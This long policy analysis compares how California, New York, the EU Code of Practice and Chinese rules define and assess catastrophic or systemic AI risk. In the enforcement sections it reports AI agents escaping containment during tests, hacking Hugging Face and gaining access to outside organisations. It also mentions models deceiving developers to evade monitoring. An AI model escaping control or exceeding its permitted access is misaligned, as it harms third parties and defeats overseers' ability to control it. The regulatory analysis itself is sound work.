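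Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. One of his two objections in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was that small, specialised models may turn out to be as dangerous as expensive ones, so a law aimed only at expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

Newsom also complained that the bill did not consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. The argument is that the danger depends on how a model is used, since the same model can word an invitation or summarise a patient's records. A law that imposes the same duties in both cases is too strict for the invitation and adds no specific protection for the patient.

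This argument is good for missed allergies and biased rankings, but it fails for catastrophic misuse, because a person who wants to misuse the model chooses the setting. He will use whichever assistant answers him, even one sold for writing letters. Shevlane and colleagues had made much the same point about dangerous capabilities in 2023. The complaint about basic functions is also a little unfair, since a developer can test a model for severe harms once, before release, without assessing everything customers do with it. The advocacy site California Compute quotes an open letter to Newsom in which the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and employees of leading AI companies called such tests "feasible and appropriate".

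The size objection is harder to answer. California Compute's reply is that the state could have passed the bill and widened it later.

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It takes no more account of the setting in which a model is used than SB 1047 did. The main change was lighter duties. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information, and it does not forbid them to release a dangerous model.

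According to AGORA's text of *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the law covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Only a "large frontier developer", meaning one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must assess its models for catastrophic risk. A start-up with less revenue that trains an equally powerful model must still report serious incidents, but it has to publish only basic facts about the model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions on use.

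A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
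- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than this kind of AI model. It also excludes lawful federal government activity and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

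Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. The framework must describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, use outside assessors and protect unreleased models from theft. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Developers must send summaries of their risk assessments for internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and these summaries stay confidential.

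The state has therefore defined the harm, while each company decides which capabilities indicate a risk of it, how to test for them and how much risk to accept. If a company breaks its own framework or misses a required report, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.2 percent of revenue. Smaller frontier developers have some duties, but the law sets no penalty for failing to meet them.

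Legislators changed several of these numbers. An early analysis for the California State Assembly gives the threshold as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill. The first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Fines could reach $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. The bill also covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means training a model on a larger model's output. That clause would have addressed part of Newsom's objection about size.

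Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendment, which she signed in March 2026, replaced almost the whole text and removed the ban on release and the distillation clause. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), New York now defines catastrophic risk just as California does, with the same exclusions and the same thresholds for computing and revenue. The remaining differences mostly concern supervision.

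| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each topic | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement every two years, name their main owners and share the supervisor's costs |
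| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Changing the rules | A state department recommends new definitions to the legislature each year | The supervisor can issue rules and require further reports |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who manage these risks | No provision in the act |

The power to issue rules may matter most. New York's supervisor could, for example, require companies to explain what they changed after an incident, but it probably could not add a new kind of harm to the definition, because its rules have to implement the act.

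### Enforcement in 2026

In the first year of California's SB 53, agents built by OpenAI broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said that this did not meet the law's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). One reason is that most of the law's categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments had limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

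New York's abandoned version would probably have required a report, because it covered behaviour that no user had requested if that behaviour was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, says Newsom should have signed the original one.

In mid-November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit calls OpenAI a "public nuisance", according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old and general legal claim that does not require fifty victims. A state can therefore sue a developer for conduct below the thresholds of a harm list,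 but such a claim gives developers little idea beforehand of what to assess.

New York is still preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Its new supervisory office opened registration on 10 November, and developers have until 1 January to sign up. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Letitia James, announced an enforcement unit a week after registration opened. A similar law in Illinois takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

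California and New York both exempt incident reports from public records law. The public will get anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

### Federal bills and pre-emption

Congress could override all of these laws, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In November 2025, Republican lawmakers tried to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025).

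In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also have pre-empted some state laws, barring states for three years from making or enforcing any "targeting the development of AI models", a phrase that seems to fit SB 53 and the RAISE Act well. The draft also required twice-yearly audits of the largest developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

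*The FRONTIER Act*, a July 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Licensed outside bodies would review whether a very large developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels" of protection against catastrophic risk, whereas the state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, leave that judgment to the company.

As of December 2026, Congress has not enacted a federal standard. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterm elections but thinks a federal standard could follow.

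### Four cases

Since California and New York share a definition, the answers below hold for both.

| Case | Large enough? | Listed pathway? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Yes, if more than 50 people could die or suffer serious injury | Yes, if the help is at expert level | Yes |
| Cyberattack on a hospital network | Perhaps | Only if the model acts without meaningful oversight or escapes control | Sometimes |
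| Biased hiring across the country | Probably not | No | No |
| Chatbot that worsens many users' mental health | Not in a single incident | No | No |

The biological weapon is the clearest case. It does not matter that a human is in charge, because the pathway for weapons has no condition about oversight. The exclusion for public information is harder to apply. It covers a model that repeats a textbook, but probably not one that works out why a particular experiment failed. If a model combines forty public papers into a working plan, the exclusion should not apply, because the plan was not publicly available in a "substantially similar form", though a developer could argue otherwise.

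An attacker who asks a chat model for code to attack the hospital and then runs it himself is supervising the attack, so it falls outside the pathway for cyberattacks. If he instead gives an agent the hospital's address on Friday and comes back on Monday, the attack probably falls within the pathway. It is unclear whether it still would if he checked on the agent on Saturday.

The attack must also be large enough to meet the law's threshold. A hospital that has to turn ambulances away for a week may cause fewer than fifty deaths and serious injuries, and doctors will disagree about which patients would have recovered without the attack. Many of the costs, such as overtime and cancelled operations, may not count as damage to property. An agent that attacked two hundred hospitals would meet the threshold more easily, if a court treated the attacks as a single incident.

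These distinctions matter less before release than after. To find out whether its model could attack hospitals unaided, a developer has to test how well the model breaks into networks, and the same test shows how much the model would help a human attacker.

Biased hiring falls outside the list of severe harms, however many people it affects. Suppose a model marks down applicants with career gaps, and 200,000 of them each lose $10,000 in wages as a result. The total loss is $2 billion, twice the threshold. But a job someone never got probably does not count as property, the rejections are not a single incident, and discrimination is not on the list of crimes. A law that starts from sensitive uses, as Colorado's does, suits this case much better.

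The chatbot case is more troubling because people may die. If a chatbot has 10 million users and seriously harms one in 100,000 of them, it harms 100 people, again twice the threshold. The law still does not apply, because the harms are separate incidents and encouraging someone's delusions is not normally murder or assault. New York's first version might have covered these harms, because it did not require a single incident, set the threshold at 100 people, and included any unsupervised conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.

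### Simple triggers and a sharp cutoff

A law that lists severe harms costs most companies little because it does not apply to them. A developer can count its computing operations and its revenue before it releases a model, so it knows early whether it has duties. As with South Korea's computing threshold, changing how the model is marketed does not change whether the law applies.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That seems reasonable if someone can check what companies publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement in California will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. New York's supervisor can require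 more information, which partly addresses this objection.

The thresholds are hard to apply in advance. Neither law specifies how probable a risk must be to count as "material", and the cutoff at 50 people can give odd results. For example, a developer might see a 10 percent chance of an accident that kills 40 people and a 0.1 percent chance of an attack that kills 1,000. The expected deaths are four for the accident and one for the attack, yet only the attack is large enough to be a catastrophic risk. There are good reasons to worry more about a single huge disaster than its expected deaths suggest, but they don't explain why the cutoff should be 50.

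Nobody can predict whether an attack would injure 45 people or 55, so developers have to ask a question they can test, such as whether the model can guide a novice through the steps of making a pathogen. The laws allow this by letting companies set capability thresholds. Developers then use the number of victims mainly to decide which capabilities to test. Victims can be counted only after a disaster, when a developer in New York may have 72 hours to decide whether it has something to report, and hospitals may not have a final count by then.

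Newsom's objection about model size also applies to the law he signed. California's legislators conceded in SB 53 that smaller or less advanced models might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that this could require another law.

The two laws also don't require developers to look for severe harms that are missing from the list. Suppose thousands of trading agents run on the same model, all sell at once and wipe out $50 billion in share values. The agents' conduct isn't a listed crime, they haven't escaped anyone's control, and losses in share value don't count. A developer that signs the EU Code of Practice has to look for such risks in addition to the four it must always assess, but in California or New York it can consider only the listed harms.

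## The EU Code of Practice, with four required risks and an open search

An assessment under the EU Code of Practice might well cover the trading agents that California and New York leave out. The European Commission published the Code's safety chapter in July 2025. Developers who sign it must consider risks to economic security, and it lists poor coordination between AI models as a possible source of risk. But each developer decides whether a sell-off by thousands of agents is a systemic risk, while the drafters have already classified four other risks as systemic.

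### The duty and the models it covers

Under Article 3(65) of the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the supply chain.

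These interests are about as broad as those in Parliament's abandoned draft. The first condition narrows the duty by excluding faults that any ordinary model might have.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises what Article 55 requires of developers on systemic risk as four duties: to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. These duties bind developers whether or not they sign the Code, which is one voluntary way of meeting them. According to the Code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so CSET overstates the benefit of signing when it describes it as a "presumption of conformity".

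The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They suggested that the Commission update the threshold, give developers a quick way to contest the presumption, or announce that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier capabilities.

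Because the definition is tied to the most advanced models, a developer could argue that a risk no longer qualifies once many models pose it. Suppose three models can break into a hospital's network unaided today, and fifty can in two years. The danger has grown, but the developer could say it is no longer specific to the most advanced models. The Code's fixed list rules out this argument for large-scale cyberattacks, at least for signatories whose models are still covered, but developers could still make it about any risk that is not on the list.

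### How the developer draws up its list

Under Measure 2.1, the developer lists risks that could come from its model and could be systemic. It starts from five types of risk, one for each interest named in the definition of systemic risk. The Code also gives examples that developers "will draw upon", including major accidents, public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, democratic processes, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material.

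The developer must consider information it can find without examining the model, such as research literature, incident databases and interviews with people the model may affect. It must also consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including accidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the Act's panel of independent scientists.

It then analyses the nature of each risk. Three "essential" characteristics repeat the legal definition, and six others count in favour of calling a risk systemic:

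- It grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the number of people the model reaches.
- It can materialise faster than anyone can respond.
- It can set off other risks.
- The damage is hard to undo.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The developer also looks at where the risk comes from. The source may be something the model can do, such as deceive people, or a tendency, such as discriminatory bias. It may also be a circumstance of the model's release, such as the number of users. The developer then decides which risks are systemic.

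The trading agents have several of these characteristics. They could all sell within minutes, the panic could spread to other markets, and nobody would let a weak model trade by itself. A developer could hardly leave this risk out in good faith if it knows investment firms use its model this way, but it might not think of the risk if it never asks its customers what they do.

The developer must add four specified risks to whatever the search identifies. The first is enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. The second is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The third is cyber offence, which covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure. The fourth is harmful manipulation, the use of persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes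 decision-makers.

None of the four required risks depends on a number of victims or a sum of money. Cyber offence includes making cyberattacks much easier for malicious people, so a developer has to consider an attacker who supervises every step. The American definition leaves this attacker out.

### Scenarios, tests and estimates

Measure 2.2 requires risk scenarios for every risk on the final list. Scenarios for cyber offence might include a criminal gang using a chat assistant to write code that locks hospitals out of their records, or an agent escaping from a test and spreading through hospital networks by itself.

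The developer then tests the model under Measure 3.2. The tests must bring out at least as much of the model's capability as a realistic attacker could, so a test of the hospital scenario should give the model the tools a criminal gang would have. The testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code treats 20 working days as enough time for most tests. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified.

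Measure 3.2 requires some open-ended tests, intended to reveal unexpected behaviour, but only as part of analysing a risk that the developer has already identified. Testers studying cyberattacks might let the model act freely in a simulated network to see what else it does, but developers do not have to run such a test just to check whether they have missed a risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* includes open-ended testing in the identification step, where it would be more likely to reveal a missed risk. Under the Code, unexpected behaviour in one test should still inform the next search for risks, because it counts as relevant information about the model.

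Measure 3.3 requires the developer to build on its scenarios by modelling how each risk could materialise. In the hospital case, the gang has to get past the model's refusals, find a flaw, break in and avoid detection long enough to do damage. The tests may show how much the model helps with each step.

Under Measure 3.4, the developer estimates the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a probability distribution, a matrix or a single word such as "moderate". The developer must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods, which ought to rule out a one-word estimate with no analysis behind it. But two developers could still report the same risk in forms that nobody can compare.

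A developer does not need outside evaluators for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for that risk. To qualify, the developer must foresee no materially different risk scenario, the model must not outscore the reference model on relevant benchmarks by more than a negligible margin, and the developer must know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates of its report to the AI Office.

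This is sensible for a smaller version of a model that the developer has already assessed. But a model released before July 2025 can be a reference model without having gone through the Code's full procedure, if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The benchmark condition also works better for some risks than for others. A model that scores lower on hacking tests is probably less dangerous to hospitals, but one that scores lower on a general benchmark may discriminate more. The developer has to consider known differences in the model's tendencies, but may not know of any if it has never tested for them.

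### Capability tiers and other limits

The developer must decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable before it continues developing, releasing or using the model. For the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A tier for cyber offence might be "can take over a well-defended company network without human help". If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must reduce them before continuing.

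For other risks, the developer can choose different criteria if tiers are not suitable. This is reasonable, since models do not become steadily more discriminatory as they become more capable. A more natural limit for discrimination would be the largest acceptable difference between a model's scores for the same CV under a German and a Turkish name. But the developer sets that limit, and the Code does not expressly require it to be measurable.

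| | Four specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the risk belongs on the list | The Code's drafters | The developer |
| How the developer defines acceptable risk | Measurable capability tiers | Capability tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable |
| Forecast of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far | Required | Required only if the developer has defined tiers |
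| Scenarios, tests and estimates | Required | Required once the developer has classified the risk as systemic |

### Discrimination in the open search

Suppose employers across Europe use a model to rank applicants, and the model marks down CVs with career gaps. The developer can't easily overlook the problem, because discrimination is among the examples it must draw on.

The developer is most likely to exclude the risk when asking whether it is specific to high-impact capabilities. A much smaller model trained on the same prejudiced text might mark down the same CVs. On a strict reading, the risk is then not systemic, however many people it affects. The counterargument is that employers will hand over their entire recruitment only to a model that seems good enough to do it, so the scale of the harm depends on the model's capabilities. This is convincing for an agent that interviews and rejects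 applicants by itself, but less so for a simple ranking, which older software could also produce.

The developer might also conclude that the impact on the EU market is too small. If, for example, the model ranked 5 million applications a year and wrongly caused one in 250 to fail, 20,000 applications would be affected. The Code does not specify whether this is significant. The developer could add that the Annex III rules for recruitment tools already deal with the problem, although those duties do not apply yet.

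A developer that keeps the risk in its assessment may still choose mild scenarios, such as a qualified applicant dropping from third place to fifth, and set a generous limit. If the developer leaves the risk out, nobody has to write scenarios for it, and the outside evaluators don't have to test for it.

The AI Office can object to a developer's decision to reject a risk, because Article 55 covers all systemic risks, whether or not the developer considers them systemic. But the Office first needs to know which risks the developer rejected. The developer must describe its search for risks in a report to the Office and keep a record of its key decisions. The Code does not expressly require the report to explain every rejection, so the Office may have to ask for the reasons.

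Discrimination can also return to the list later, but only if someone notices that it has happened. Signatories must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning that their model led to a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, and they must consider such incidents in their next search for risks.

### The dispute over the required list

The drafters moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one in the third draft of March 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*. The optional list also included privacy, freedom of expression, major accidents, critical infrastructure, financial stability and democratic processes.

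CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued that this contradicted the Act. CDT, a digital rights organisation, pointed out that the definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and that Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, gives harmful bias and loss of privacy as examples. Civil society groups objected in a joint letter, also published by CDT (2025), that developers would treat fundamental rights as background information when they should be a starting point for investigation. The groups also noted that one of the draft's commitments applied only to risks that developers had identified themselves.

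The drafters' position is easiest to defend from the definition of systemic risk. They later called the link to the most advanced capabilities its "core component", and biased hiring software existed long before models with such capabilities. CDT shows that discrimination can be a systemic risk, but its appearance as an example in a preamble does not require every developer to assess it for every model. But manipulation is on the required list even though small models can write propaganda. The Code describes manipulation in terms of significantly enhanced capabilities, and the drafters could have treated discrimination the same way by limiting it to models that can make decisions about large numbers of people without help.

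The final text met the critics part of the way.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety commitments | 16 | 10 |
| What the developer does | Selects risks "significant enough to warrant further assessment" | Identifies risks through a set procedure |
| Status of the longer list of risks | "For potential consideration" | Examples the developer must draw upon |
| Discrimination | Optional | Must be considered, but the developer decides whether it is systemic |

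The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) already warned that a missing commitment would not free developers from their duty to assess systemic risks. The four required risks seem to have stayed the same since that draft, as a sample company safety policy by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, drew mainly on it and lists the same four.

WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* argues that the final version put companies' interests ahead of civil society's requests for stronger protection of rights. This criticism is partly fair because developers still decide which risks on the longer list to assess in full, but they can no longer ignore the list, which is a real improvement.

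### Who signed, and what outsiders can see

CSET reported in July 2025 that OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic had expressed support for the Code and that Meta had refused to sign. The Commission's list of signatories that August included all four supporters and xAI, which signed only the safety chapter and so has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta still has to comply with Article 55, but it can choose its own method.

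It is hard to find out what the signatories do about risks beyond the required four. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* presents the four as "known unacceptable risks". METR wrote it for an imaginary company, so it is weak evidence of what real developers do. But a company that used it as a template would start with detailed plans for the four risks and have to work out for itself what to do about discrimination or trading agents.

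The AI Office receives the full safety policies and model reports. The public gets only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises this as a serious limit on outside scrutiny. The limit matters more for the open search than for the four specified risks. Outsiders know that a signatory must test for cyber offence, so they can ask for the results. But they may never learn that a developer considered discrimination and dismissed it in a paragraph.

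### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It used its new powers that month, when the Commission demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies.

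On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The requests followed a hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer and a test in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

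*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Formal investigations may follow in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission is still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. For a company with $500 million in sales, the maximum fine would be $15 million, fifteen times California's maximum for one violation.

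The companies have a plausible defence, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. Stanciuc reports the opposing view that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

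The Code gives the Commission some help here. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, to isolate models so that they can't copy themselves out, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, regardless of the number of victims. A signatory can't easily claim that it saw no need to assess its tests. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act to research that legislators exempted, so a court may have to decide.

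Both incidents concern loss of control and cyberattacks, which are on the required list. The Commission has not publicly challenged a developer for leaving out a risk outside that list, and it may be poorly equipped to do so. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament argue that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. A risk that a developer never tested for is even harder to check, because there are no results to examine.

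### Comparing results and limiting the work

Assessments of the required risks have problems too. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, which the research organisation GovAI published in October 2026, found that tests for biological risk are difficult to compare across companies because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. If one developer reports that its model doubled the number of novices who completed a laboratory task, and another reports that its model correctly answered 80 percent of the questions on an expert exam, nobody can tell which model would help a terrorist more.

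GovAI also found that companies mostly test the standard public version of a model and pay less consistent attention to versions for selected users. If a developer gives vetted virologists a version that refuses fewer requests, tests of the public version reveal little about what someone could do with that version after stealing a virologist's password. GovAI also notes that outsiders know little about how companies respond to worrying findings before and after release.

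Its priorities include testing these special versions, reporting how well safeguards withstand misuse, and specifying in advance what the company will do at each capability threshold. It also recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological tasks. That last idea seems easiest to apply to other risks. A common format for comparing identical CVs under different names, for example, would make it harder for a developer to choose the one test that makes its model look fair.

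The open search gives developers a poor incentive, because they can save time and money by deciding that a risk outside the required four is not systemic. Suppose a developer allows 20 working days of testing for each risk. The four required risks take 80 days if one team tests them in turn. If the search finds eight more systemic risks, the total rises to 240 days, and each new risk may also need outside evaluators.

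*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), a *Science* article from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, addresses the cost of testing more generally. EU law requires regulators to match their demands to their aims, and the article proposes developing scientific methods for applying this principle to model evaluations. The Code allows less scrutiny for smaller risks but gives no method for deciding how much less. With a good method, a developer could examine discrimination using a cheap automated test on a few thousand CVs, and would then have less reason to drop that risk from its list at the start.

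## Chinese laws, standards and proposals

China's official test for chat assistants offered to the public includes nine kinds of discriminatory content. Companies that offer these assistants therefore have less choice about assessing discrimination than developers who sign the EU Code of Practice, who can still decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk. However, China has little binding law on the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

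China has no general AI law. It has binding rules for particular kinds of service, a security assessment for generative AI offered to the public, and a voluntary framework that grades risks. Scholars have drafted general AI laws, which set the scope of assessment quite differently from the rules in force.

### The legislative position in late 2026

Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November that China still had no national law devoted to AI. The day before, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, had promised faster work on a comprehensive one. The agency also wants legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), which covers the close of the legislature's standing committee session on 6 November, mentions one AI item, an international agreement to set up a World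 AI Cooperation Organization.

The government has moved back and forth on an AI law. Its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft, but the 2025 plan mentioned only "legislation for the sound development of AI", according to Geopolitechs' *China’s AI Law* (2025). The 2026 plan called for faster work on "comprehensive" legislation, according to the newspaper Legal Daily's (法治日报) *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). The standing committee's own 2026 plan is more cautious. It has the relevant bodies research and draft legislation but sets no date for the committee to deliberate.

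Legislation on single applications is moving faster. In August the standing committee began reviewing a road safety amendment with a new chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China reviews road safety law amendment with new autonomous driving rules* (2026).

### Rules for particular services

In *Progressive AI regulation*, the law professor Zhang (2026) traces each main set of rules to a problem that officials had already noticed.

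| Year | What the rules cover | The problem behind them |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Algorithms that recommend or rank content | Manipulated opinion, unfair competition, opaque decisions |
| 2022 | Realistic artificial images, audio and video | Misinformation and stolen identities |
| 2023 | Generative AI services for the public | Harmful content and bias in many settings at once |
| 2025 | Labels on AI-generated content | People cannot tell what is artificial |
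| 2026 | Systems that imitate a person, such as AI companions | Emotional dependence and isolation |

These five sets of rules are lists of uses in a sense, but they classify a system by the type of service it provides, whereas the EU's list mostly classifies it by the decision it affects. A companion app for lonely people, for example, fits none of the EU's eight areas, but China has had specific rules for such apps since 2026. None of the five Chinese sets is about hiring, which the EU's list includes.

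The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI matter most for general-purpose systems. They apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt companies that build or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which in practice includes most public chatbots. These duties therefore depend on whether a service is public and could influence opinion, not on the computing power behind the model or the customer's purpose.

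A chat assistant that a personnel manager can open in her browser would need the assessment, but a screening tool that a supermarket chain built for its own staff probably would not, even though it determines who gets a job.

The authorities enforce this duty. In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator announced action against generative AI services that had skipped the required assessment or had no safeguards against prohibited content. Geopolitechs reports that three companies had restored their services without approval after the regulator ordered them offline. The violators included a website that cloned a user's voice without consent and another that produced instructions for publishing people's private information.

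### The test and its 31 risks

The technical document TC260-003, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, explains how to do the assessment and lists 31 risks in five groups. A national standard developed from it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. Both are formally voluntary, but a company that ignores them will find it hard to get its service through the assessment.

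| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, region, sex, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy | 20 |
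| Unreliability in services with special safety needs | 2 | Wrong medical information | 20 |

The provider writes at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 at random. At least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse, drawn from the first two groups, and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The second limit is sensible because a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything that sounded political.

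Reviewers also test the training data by reading at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, at least 96 percent of which must be free of the listed risks.

A company can finish this test. It knows what to look for, how many questions to write and what score it needs, which nobody could say of a duty to assess every foreseeable risk. But the score is less informative than it looks. The minimums add up to

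17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130 questions,

so the provider can choose the topics of the other 870. Suppose it adds them all to the first two groups. Each of the 14 remaining risks then has 20 questions out of 2,000, or about 10 in a random draw of 1,000. A model that gets every privacy question wrong loses about one percentage point. It could fail ten of the 14 risks completely and still score about 90 percent, provided that it made no other mistakes. A separate pass mark for each risk would solve this.

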